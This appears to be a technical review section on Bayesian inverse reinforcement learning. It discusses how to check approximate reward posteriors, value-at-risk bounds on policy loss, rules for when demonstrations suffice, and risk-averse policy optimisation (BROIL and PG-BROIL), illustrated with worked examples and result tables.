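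ValueWalk passed this check, but AVRIL's entropy tended to rise with more trajectories, and its log-likelihood improved consistently only on the lander task. On that task, the log-likelihood started at about −10 per action, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the expert's choice among only four actions. AVRIL was evidently overfitting when it had few demonstrations. But AVRIL's action predictions come from its Q-network, so they don't test the reward encoder's variances.

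Simulation can test whether the approximate posterior's variances are accurate. Each repetition draws a reward function from the prior, solves the planning problem only once to generate demonstrations, and runs the inference method on them. Over a few hundred repetitions, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the true rewards.

The prior also passes this test, so the simulation should also compare log-densities. In the one-decision example, the exact posterior raises the average log-density by 0.23 relative to the prior, and QVIRL raises it by 0.19. AVRIL with λ = 0.9 lowers it by 0.88, so a user would have been better off with the prior. Reporting coverage separately for visited and unvisited states would also help, because wide intervals at unvisited states can hide overconfidence at visited ones.

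For finite problems with known transition probabilities, QVIRL's approximation can be checked more directly, because ValueWalk's formula gives the exact posterior density of any set of Q-values, up to a constant, without planning. One can draw samples from QVIRL and weight each by its exact density divided by QVIRL's density. If a few samples receive nearly all the weight, the approximation is poor. If the weights are similar, the weighted samples can serve as a closer approximation to the exact posterior.

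In the one-decision example, 1,000 weighted samples from QVIRL are equivalent to about 940 exact ones. For AVRIL with λ = 0.9, the weights have infinite variance because AVRIL's distribution is too narrow to cover the tails of the exact posterior. This check becomes stricter as the number of unknowns grows. If QVIRL had the same small mismatch for each of 64 independent rewards, 1,000 weighted samples would be equivalent to only about 20 exact ones. So a poor result on a large problem doesn't mean that the approximation is bad for any single reward.

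When the true score is known, the posterior can also be tested on the predicted returns of whole policies. Brown and Niekum plotted the predicted distribution of returns for four stages of a partly trained Atari agent, next to the actual game scores. Such plots can show whether better policies get higher predicted returns, but not whether the distributions have the right width, because the length constraint on the weights leaves the predicted returns on an arbitrary scale.

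## Bounding a policy's loss from sampled rewards

Before a hospital lets a robot lift patients using a policy learned from demonstrations, it will want to know how badly that policy might perform. Nobody can measure this directly because the true reward is unknown, but one can score the policy under each reward sampled from the posterior and look at the worst few per cent of the results. Brown and Niekum (2017) turned this idea into a numerical bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

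### Policy loss and value at risk

The policy loss is the return that a policy π gives up compared with the best possible policy for a reward R:

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V(π, R) is the policy's expected return from the usual starting states, and V*(R) is the highest expected return any policy can reach. Each sampled reward gives one sampled loss. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that the loss is at or below with posterior probability at least α.

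In the one-decision example, suppose the observer has seen one "go". The policy "go" loses nothing if r is positive and loses −r if r is negative. The exact posterior puts 5% of its probability below −0.66, so the 95% VaR is 0.66. For the policy "stop", which loses r whenever r is positive, it is 1.96. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

Doubling every reward doubles the loss without changing which policy is best, so a bound on the loss is hard to interpret unless the rewards have a fixed scale. To fix the scale, Brown and Niekum write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

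### From sorted losses to a bound

The 95th smallest of 100 sampled losses is the obvious estimate of the 95% VaR, but it has only a 38% chance of being at or above the true VaR. Any of the five larger losses is a safer upper bound.

Each independent sample falls below the VaR with probability 0.95, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution. The j-th smallest loss is a valid upper bound as long as no more than j − 1 samples fall below the VaR:

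P(VaR ≤ j-th smallest loss) = P( Binomial(100, 0.95) ≤ j − 1 )

With 100 samples, the 99th smallest loss fails as an upper bound on the 95% VaR only if 99 or all 100 losses fall below the VaR. These outcomes have probabilities 100 × 0.95^99 × 0.05 = 0.031 and 0.95^100 = 0.006, so the bound holds with 96% confidence. The 98th smallest loss would give only 88% confidence. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss doesn't give a bound with 95% confidence.

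The VaR level describes uncertainty about the reward, while the confidence level covers the error from a limited number of samples. Drawing more samples brings the bound closer to the VaR, but only more evidence about the reward can reduce the VaR.

MCMC samples aren't independent, so the stated confidence is too high. Suppose the sampler rejects most proposals, and a list of 100 rewards contains only 20 independent ones, each repeated five times. The 99th smallest loss is then the largest of 20, and the confidence drops from 96% to 64%. Brown and Niekum kept every 20th of 10,000 steps to reduce the correlation, but they don't report how many independent samples this left.

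### Coverage on grids and a driving task

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 tiles with eight types of terrain, using policies from an older inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The next table gives the average bound after one, five and nine demonstrations, and how often the bound was at or above the true loss. The last row gives a bound that Syed and Schapire proved for the same algorithm in 2008.

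| | 1 | 5 | 9 | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound is useless here because no policy can lose more than 10 when rewards on these grids differ by at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9. The VaR bounds are informative after a single demonstration, but their guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior, whereas the older bound holds for any true reward. Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from a uniform distribution and used a uniform prior, so the test shows that the method works when the prior is right.

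A wrong rationality coefficient β did make the bounds fail. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, assuming β = 50 often produced bounds below the true loss, while values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Brown and Niekum also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, which discards evidence about how consistently the demonstrator chose an action. For instance, ten choices of "go" in the one-decision example would count as one.

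The driving test compared three policies after one 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Brown and Niekum compared the bound with a simpler bound that ignores how likely each reward is and assumes the worst reward.

| Policy | Collisions | 95% VaR bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
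| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound puts the safe driver last because that driver's lane choices differ most from the demonstration.

### One feature sum per policy

Computing V*(R) takes forward planning for every sampled reward, which rules this method out for Atari games. Bayesian REX samples only the weights on 64 frozen features, and this makes a policy's return very cheap to compute:

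V(π, w) = w · Φ(π)

Φ(π) is the policy's expected feature sum over a game. Brown and colleagues estimate it once, from 100 recorded games, and then take its dot product with each sampled weight vector. With 9,750 samples, the whole evaluation takes 624,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop.

This shortcut gives the return of a known policy but not V*(R), so Brown and colleagues bound the return instead of the loss. They use the 5% quantile of the sampled returns as their lower bound and skip the order-statistic step. By the earlier rough estimate, the chain contains only about a hundred independent draws in the directions that the rankings don't constrain. If the return depends mostly on those directions, the true posterior probability that it falls below the reported quantile could easily be from 2% to 9%.

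Bounds on return and on loss can also favour different policies. In the one-decision example, the 5% quantile of the return is −0.66 for "go" and 0 for "stop", so a cautious user would choose "stop". But the 95% VaR of the loss is much lower for "go" (0.66) than for "stop" (1.96). Comparing two policies directly would avoid part of this problem with almost no extra computation, since the difference in their returns is w · (Φ(π₁) − Φ(π₂)).

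### Atari policies under the posterior

Brown and colleagues evaluated up to seven policies per game. Policies A to D are successive stages of an agent trained on the true score. A fifth policy was trained on the posterior mean reward and a sixth on the most probable reward. The last takes no actions, which in some games keeps it alive until the emulator stops. Each entry gives the predicted mean return, the lower bound and the true score.

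| | Beam Rider | Breakout | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1, 7.9, 481 | 1.5, 0.5, 2 | 325, 48, 7 | 24.3, 10.8, 339 | 45, 21, 195 |
| B | 22.7, 11.9, 703 | 6.3, 3.7, 16 | 329, 52, 26 | 53.6, 24.1, 827 | 109, 49, 436 |
| C | 45.5, 24.9, 1,829 | 10.6, 5.8, 28 | 425, 136, 145 | 56.0, 25.4, 872 | 149, 63.6, 575 |
| D | 57.6, 31.5, 2,587 | 13.9, 6.2, 41 | 526, 193, 200 | 55.8, 25.3, 888 | 151, 63.8, 598 |
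| Mean reward | – | – | 1,207, 548, 497 | – | 417, 172, 1,144 |
| Most probable reward | – | 98.2, −370, 401 | 395, 113, 134 | – | 360, 145, 928 |
| Idle | 102.5, −1,557, 0 | 41.2, 1.0, 0 | 246, −32, 0 | 2,472, 843, 0 | 19, 4, 0 |

Beam Rider is the game where the bound succeeds. The idle policy has the highest predicted mean, but its bound is far below that of every other policy. Some sampled rewards give a positive value to merely staying alive and others a negative one, and even small differences per frame add up over 99,994 frames.

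In Seaquest the bound fails completely, giving the idle policy more than 30 times the value of any other. The predicted return per frame is about 0.025 for both the idle policy and policy D, but the idle policy survives about 44 times as long. The learned reward therefore seems to depend mostly on survival, and this pattern is consistent across the samples.

In Breakout, the best policy scores 401 but gets the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues point out that the best demonstration scored only 32, so the rankings contain little evidence about play at that level. The low bound reasonably reflects this lack of evidence, but a user who chose the policy with the highest bound would pick policy D, which scores a tenth as much as the best policy.

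Choosing the policy with the highest bound finds the best one listed in three of the five games, as does choosing the one with the highest predicted mean. Switching from the mean to the bound corrects the choice in Beam Rider but makes it wrong in Breakout.

Extra rankings fixed both failures. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the idle policy, ranked last, and that policy's bound fell to −578. In Breakout, they added one game from the best policy and one from the idle policy, and the bounds moved to 289 and −13.5, respectively. But someone has to notice the problem before they can rank the right recording.

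The results also depend heavily on the features. With the 2019 features, Brown and Niekum's bounds ranked all seven Breakout policies correctly. The idle policy had a predicted mean of 6,256 and a bound of −135. In Enduro, however, the policy with the best score had the lowest bound.

Policies trained on the inferred reward are a harder test because training can exploit errors that all the samples share. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 frames of two Beam Rider policies. The policy trained on the inferred reward had a bound of 38 and a score of 649, while the policy trained on the true score had a bound of 20 and a score of 2,135.

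The bound correctly ordered recordings of four styles of human play in Beam Rider, including one in which the player moved and fired but tried to miss, and four in Enduro. In Space Invaders, a player who hid and never fired got a higher bound than one who scored 315, because the player who hid lasted longer. Cutting every recording to 600 frames removed that error.

The paper also reports the same kind of bound for an ensemble of five T-REX networks and for a dropout network. The next table shows the number of games in which each method ranked policies A to D correctly, and the number in which it ranked the idle policy below policy A.

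| | A to D in order | Idle policy below A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Dropout ordered the stages of training perfectly, but a reward for survival alone would get most of these comparisons right, because policies from better stages usually survive longer. That reward would also overrate the idle policy. The ensemble always gave the idle policy a low bound, but it often gave good policies low bounds too.

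### When the guarantee is false

A VaR bound describes the loss under the posterior that produced the samples. If that posterior is too narrow, the bound is too low, and the calculation doesn't show the error. The next table shows what several approximations would imply about the loss of "go" after one observation, assuming unlimited samples.

| Source of the samples | Claimed 95% bound | Exact posterior probability of a larger loss |
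|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.66 | 5% |
| QVIRL | 1.07 | 1% |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 4% |
| AVRIL, λ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Ensemble, restarts only | 0 | 22% |

Every member of the ensemble estimates r as 0.52, so the ensemble's bound on the loss of "go" is zero. On the random grids, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained only about half of the true rewards, so bounds computed from its samples would be unreliable.

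A missing feature has the same effect. If the features in the robot feeding task left out the food, spilling it would add nothing to the loss under any sampled reward. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler mixes quickly and the rankings are accurate.

Even with the exact posterior, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for a particular true reward. If r is −1, the agent picks "go" by mistake 12% of the time. When it does, the policy "go" loses 1, which exceeds the bound of 0.66. The 95% applies across all the rewards that could have led to the observed choice, weighted by the prior, so its accuracy depends on the prior's accuracy.

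### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

A robot can use the same bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) divide the policy loss by the loss of a random policy. The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one no better than random. The robot stops when a 95%-confidence bound on the VaR of this ratio falls below a threshold the user chooses.

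In the one-decision example, the ratio for "go" is 0 if r is positive and 2 if r is negative, since the random policy picks "go" half the time. The exact probability that r is negative is 22% after one "go", 10% after two and 4.7% after three. A robot that must be 95% certain that r is positive would stop after the third. If it used samples from the ensemble in the last table instead of the exact probabilities, it would stop after the first.

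Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones, which stop when the policy no longer changes or when it predicts held-out demonstrations correctly. On simulated grid and driving tasks, their rule nearly always stopped at the right time and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The stable-policy rule needed slightly fewer than theirs but often stopped too early. With noisy demonstrations, false declarations of success stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

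In a study with 11 people, the robot asked for demonstrations in 22% of the states on the grid and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the simpler rules. Participants also rated its policies higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

If the robot checks the bound after every demonstration, its chance of stopping too early because of unlucky samples can be well above 5%. Each check draws new samples and has up to a 5% chance of producing a bound below the true VaR, and the robot stops at the first bound that is low enough. Repeated checking doesn't invalidate an exact posterior, because its probabilities are correct for whatever data have arrived.

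Trinh and colleagues also propose stopping when the policy beats an existing one by a given percentage. Their formula divides the improvement by the existing policy's return, which gives the wrong sign when that return is negative. For example, raising a return from −10 to −5 counts as a 50% loss.

Whatever the stopping rule, a robot can't learn from a situation that its demonstrations never contain. If a situation arises with probability 1%, then 100 independent demonstrations miss it 37% of the time. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses such a missing situation to prove a worst-case limit on learning. In its proof, the demonstrator's choice is informative in only one rare context, and the limit follows from the chance that no demonstration includes that context. A posterior can account for such a situation only through its prior,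 so a robot whose prior implies that unfamiliar situations are harmless may conclude that it has enough demonstrations.

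## Choosing policies that do well across sampled rewards

The bounds in the previous section are for evaluating a finished policy. We can also use sampled rewards to choose a policy that earns a good return on average and avoids disastrous returns under the worst of them. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, an efficient method for finding such a policy. BROIL protects only against rewards that were sampled, so it depends on how well the samples cover the tails of the posterior.

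### The average of the worst cases

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a policy's return at level α is its average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. At α = 0.9, one sorts the sampled rewards by the policy's return under each and averages the returns in the worst tenth. Value at risk (VaR) is only the return at which that tail begins, so it doesn't change if returns within the tail get worse. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

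CVaR is easier to optimise because it can be written as

CVaR = max over c of { c − E[ max(0, c − return) ] / (1 − α) }

where c is a cutoff and the expectation averages how far the return falls short of it. BROIL maximises a weighted sum:

η · (mean return) + (1 − η) · CVaR

η is the paper's weight λ, renamed here to avoid confusion with AVRIL's λ. Setting η = 1 gives the policy for the posterior mean reward, while at η = 0 the objective depends only on the tail.

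Suppose there are ten equally likely sampled rewards. Policy A returns 10 under nine of them and −20 under the other, while policy B always returns 5. A has the higher mean, 7, but its worst-tenth return is −20. Its score is 7η − 20(1 − η), which exceeds 5 only if η is above 25/27, or about 0.93. A user who puts even 10% of the weight on the worst tenth would therefore choose B. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

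### One linear program for all the samples

With finitely many states and known transition probabilities, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming. The main unknowns are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return under the i-th sampled reward is then a simple sum, ρ_i = Σ u(s, a) · R_i(s, a). For N equally likely samples, the program maximises

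η · (1/N) · Σ_i ρ_i + (1 − η) · [ c − Σ_i z_i / ((1 − α)N) ]

subject to these constraints:

- z_i ≥ c − ρ_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every sampled reward, so z_i is the shortfall below the cutoff.
- Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · u(s′, a′) for every state s, where p₀(s) is the probability of starting there. Visits to a state must equal starts plus arrivals.
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

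Dividing u(s, a) by its total over the actions in s gives the policy. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the shortfalls. With that sign, the z_i could grow without limit and the program would have no solution.)

The program handles all the sampled rewards together, whereas bounding the policy loss requires a separate planning run for each reward. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

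The best policy may choose actions at random. Suppose a policy A′ has the same returns as A, except that it gets −20 under a different one of the ten rewards. Tossing a coin to choose between A and A′ gives an expected return of −5 under each of those two rewards and 10 under the others. The mean is still 7, but the worst-tenth return rises from −20 to −5. If one of the two bad rewards is the true one, the agent still gets −20 half the time. This CVaR leaves out that risk because it measures uncertainty about the reward and averages over the coin toss.

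Brown and colleagues found such a mixed policy for a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while neglect is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. They drew 2,000 rewards from a prior and set α to 0.99. The policy never replaces a part at η = 1, but at η = 0 it always replaces parts in the last of four stages of wear and sometimes in the two stages before it. Their plots show a large gain in CVaR for a small loss in mean return. But the tail at α = 0.99 contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, and the program optimized the policy for those 20, so the policy's worst-case return would probably be somewhat lower on fresh samples.

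### Measuring against the demonstrator

A second version of BROIL replaces the policy's return with its return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward, so a low return counts as a risk only if the demonstrator would have done better. This can reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose the demonstrator would earn 8 under the nine ordinary rewards and −22 under the bad one. Policy A then does better than the demonstrator by 2 under every reward, while B does worse by 3 under the ordinary rewards and better by 27 under the bad one. A has both the higher mean and the higher CVaR, so it is the better choice for every η.

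The two versions also behaved differently on a small grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration showed that the demonstrator preferred white cells and wanted to reach the exit, but not how bad red cells were. With 2,000 posterior samples and α = 0.95, the policy for the mean reward took a shortcut through red cells. At η = 0, the version measured against the demonstrator avoided red cells because the demonstrator had never entered one. The other version still crossed one red cell, because white cells might be bad too, so a long detour through them was also risky.

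Both versions of BROIL did better, averaged over the posterior samples, than a method that assumes the worst possible reward and one that ignores risk. This comparison favours BROIL because it optimises the quantities being compared. The test has no true reward, so it doesn't show that the cautious policies are better in practice.

### A gradient that follows the worst rewards

A linear program can't handle continuous states or unknown transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore optimise the same objective by reinforcement learning. One step of their method, PG-BROIL, goes like this:

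1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward, which gives an estimated return v_i for each.
3. Find the best cutoff c by trying each v_i in the CVaR formula.
4. Give each sampled reward a weight, and make actions more likely if they look good under the weighted rewards.

The weight of reward R_i is

P(R_i) · ( η + (1 − η)/(1 − α) ) if v_i ≤ c, and P(R_i) · η otherwise

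and the gradient estimate is the average over the recorded trajectories of

Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · Σ_i weight_i · A_i(s_t, a_t)

Here A_i is the advantage of an action under reward R_i, or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Sampling more rewards requires more scoring but no additional interaction with the environment.

Suppose the agent currently follows policy A, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.5. The bad reward gets a weight of 0.1 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.55, and the other nine get 0.05 each. Consider an action with an advantage of 1 under the nine ordinary rewards and −2 under the bad one. Its average advantage is 0.7, so training on the mean reward would make it more likely, but PG-BROIL makes it less likely because its weighted advantage is 0.45 − 1.10 = −0.65.

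The printed weights are correct only if the rewards at or below the cutoff have a total probability of exactly 1 − α. One experiment uses seven equally spaced values of an unknown reward with α = 0.95. If these values are equally likely, the worst reward alone has probability 1/7, and the formula multiplies its share of the gradient by 20/7, or about 2.9. Setting η to 0.5 then gives the same gradient direction as correct weights with η = 0.26. This makes the policy more cautious than the user asked for, by an amount that depends on the number of sampled rewards.

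### Results on simulated robots

In the first experiments, Javed and colleagues specified the distribution over rewards themselves. In one, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing an area that was slightly beneficial on average but had a 5% chance of being very harmful. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, but the text and the results fit this description.) As η fell, the robot avoided the area more. At η = 0, training became unstable, and the policy had a lower mean and CVaR than the one trained with η = 0.2.

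Later experiments used posteriors inferred by Bayesian REX from a few rankings. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It learns from three ranked pairs of human demonstrations. In Reacher, an arm should reach a target, and no demonstration enters a certain region. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
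|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| Risk-averse GAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

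Reacher shows the benefit of caution most clearly. Every sampled reward gave the target a high value, but the weight on the unknown region ranged from −1 to 1 across samples and happened to be positive on average. An agent trained on the mean reward therefore often entered the region. PG-BROIL mostly avoided it and still spent about as much time at the target.

The TrashBot result is harder to interpret. The mean reward gave roughly equal weight to collecting trash and to being in the white area, and a robot can do both at once. A policy that collected more trash without leaving the white area should also have scored higher under the mean reward, so the agent trained on it probably got stuck at a poor solution. Part of PG-BROIL's advantage may therefore come from an objective that was easier to optimise. In a separate comparison in the appendix, PG-BROIL also spent an average of 2.0 steps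 in the grey border instead of 0.1.

On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, while the other methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The sampled rewards differed in how much getting hit mattered, so PG-BROIL's agent learned to avoid punches as well as land them.

The paper reports the value of η that worked best, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't choose η that way. The choice of α also matters, because η had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower.

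TrashBot had only 20 posterior samples, so at α = 0.95 the CVaR is the return under a single sampled reward. If a policy were disastrous under 5% of the posterior, 20 independent samples would include none of those rewards 36% of the time.

### Uncertain rewards and bad luck

Risk-averse GAIL did poorly in both tests because it uses CVaR to avoid unlucky trajectories under one learned reward. BROIL instead averages returns over trajectories and guards against having the wrong reward.

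Several recent papers combine CVaR or similar risk measures with uncertainty about other parts of the problem. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates a posterior over the transition probabilities as the agent gathers experience. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) alternates between updating a posterior over the environment's parameters and improving the policy by gradient steps. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over both transitions and rewards, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent observes its rewards.

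*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) learns rewards from preferences, some of them corrupted, and applies CVaR to the return of a trajectory. It keeps a set of plausible rewards and plans for the most favourable one, because it also uses the resulting trajectory for its next question to the human. This optimism suits an agent that is still collecting feedback, but BROIL's caution is better when the agent has to act on the feedback it already has.

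### When the samples leave out the bad reward

If an overconfident posterior leaves out the one bad reward in the ten-reward example, policy A returns 10 under all nine remaining samples. Its mean and CVaR are then both 10, so it beats B for every η, however risk-averse the objective is.

A can be chosen even if the approximate posterior still includes the bad reward. If the posterior gives that reward probability p ≤ 0.1, the worst-tenth return of A is 10 − 300p, which exceeds 5 once p is below 1.7%. Underestimating the true probability of 10% by more than a factor of six therefore makes A the choice for every η.

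CVaR guards against moderate errors in the posterior, but it can't account for rewards to which the posterior assigns zero probability. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest expected value under any of a set of reweighted distributions. At α = 0.9, the reweighting can multiply a reward's probability by up to ten, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

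The one-decision example shows how much the choice depends on the approximation. "Stop" always returns 0, so a BROIL user picks "go" only if its weighted score is positive. The table uses the posteriors after one observation of "go".

| Posterior | Mean return of "go" | Worst-tenth return | "Go" wins if η is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61 | −0.75 | 0.55 |
| Laplace | 0.52 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
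| QVIRL | 0.47 | −1.18 | 0.71 |
| AVRIL, λ = 0.9 | 0.49 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble, restarts only | 0.52 | 0.52 | any value |

A user with η = 0.4 should choose "stop", but AVRIL's samples would lead them to choose "go". QVIRL's distribution is too wide, which is the safer error here.

### Cautious policies on one hundred grids

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested cautious policies on the 100 random grids they had used to measure posterior quality. For each method, they derived one policy from the mean reward and another by maximising the worst-tenth return under that method's own posterior (η = 0 and α = 0.9). They then scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's samples, which stand in for the exact posterior. On their scale, a random policy earns 0 under the true reward and the optimal one earns 100. The table includes standard errors.

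| Policy | True reward | Mean over exact posterior | Worst tenth of exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
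| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | −17.1 ± 1.3 |

Optimising CVaR raised the worst-tenth return by 2.2 points for ValueWalk and 0.7 for QVIRL, but both gains are smaller than the standard errors. All the policies ran on the same 100 grids, so the standard errors of the differences could be much smaller, but the paper doesn't report them. Some gain for ValueWalk was likely anyway, because its cautious policy optimises the quantity shown in the last column.

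The two methods differ more clearly in how much caution reduced mean return. With ValueWalk, mean return fell by 4.4 points for a gain of 2.2, which is worthwhile for a user with η below about 0.33. With QVIRL, it fell by 16.8 points for a gain of 0.7, which would be worthwhile only if η were below 0.04.

QVIRL's cautious policy evidently guards against the wrong rewards, because it does well in the worst tenth of QVIRL's posterior, and that tail doesn't match the exact posterior's. Bajgar and colleagues also conclude that QVIRL captures the tails less accurately than the mean. This can happen despite QVIRL's good coverage on single tiles, because a policy's worst cases depend on which tiles are bad together. QVIRL's normal distributions also miss long negative tails, which may contribute to the mismatch.

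Optimising CVaR raised AVRIL's mean return from 5.4 to 27.1 in the paper's table, although the paper states that it lowered the mean return for all methods. An increase couldn't happen with an accurate posterior, because the policy optimised for the mean reward has the highest mean return by definition. AVRIL's mean reward must be so inaccurate that almost any change would help. Its CVaR policy is still far worse than either of QVIRL's policies.

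The posterior may also overestimate the returns of all these policies. ValueWalk's first policy has a mean return of 112 under the posterior but 75 under the true reward. Some of this gap may come from the scaling, which uses each grid's true reward. Some may come from the prior, which doesn't account for the best tiles ending the episode, so sampled rewards can include very valuable tiles where the agent could stay forever. If so, the worst-tenth returns are also too high.

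### Does caution make a policy timid?

A policy optimized only for the worst cases may do nothing useful. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. To avoid this, they include the mean return in the objective. The user controls how cautious the policy is by setting η and α, and can choose different values for a car and a vacuum cleaner.

BROIL is also less conservative than a rule that assumes the worst in each state separately. Suppose a path crosses two tiles, and each is worth −20 under a different sampled reward and 0 otherwise. A state-by-state rule would give the path a return of −40, although no sampled reward makes both tiles bad. BROIL evaluates the whole path under one reward at a time, so the path's worst return is −20.

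Caution also decreases as evidence accumulates. In the one-decision example, the worst-tenth return of "go" is −0.75 after one observation but about 0.6 after ten. By then, "go" is the right choice for every η.

The grid results suggest that a cautious policy sometimes seems too timid because the posterior is poor. ValueWalk's cautious policy earned as much under the true reward as its ordinary one, while QVIRL's earned about 4 points less. If a cautious policy seems too timid, it is therefore worth checking the posterior before raising η.

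The objection remains strong for places that the demonstrations never cover. The policy that is optimal under the true reward has a worst-tenth return of −4.1 on these grids, because it crosses tiles that the demonstrations give almost no information about. A cautious agent would avoid many of those tiles even when they are harmless, and it can't learn that they are harmless if it only follows its own policy. Unless someone shows the agent what the demonstrator would do there, it will keep taking unnecessary detours.
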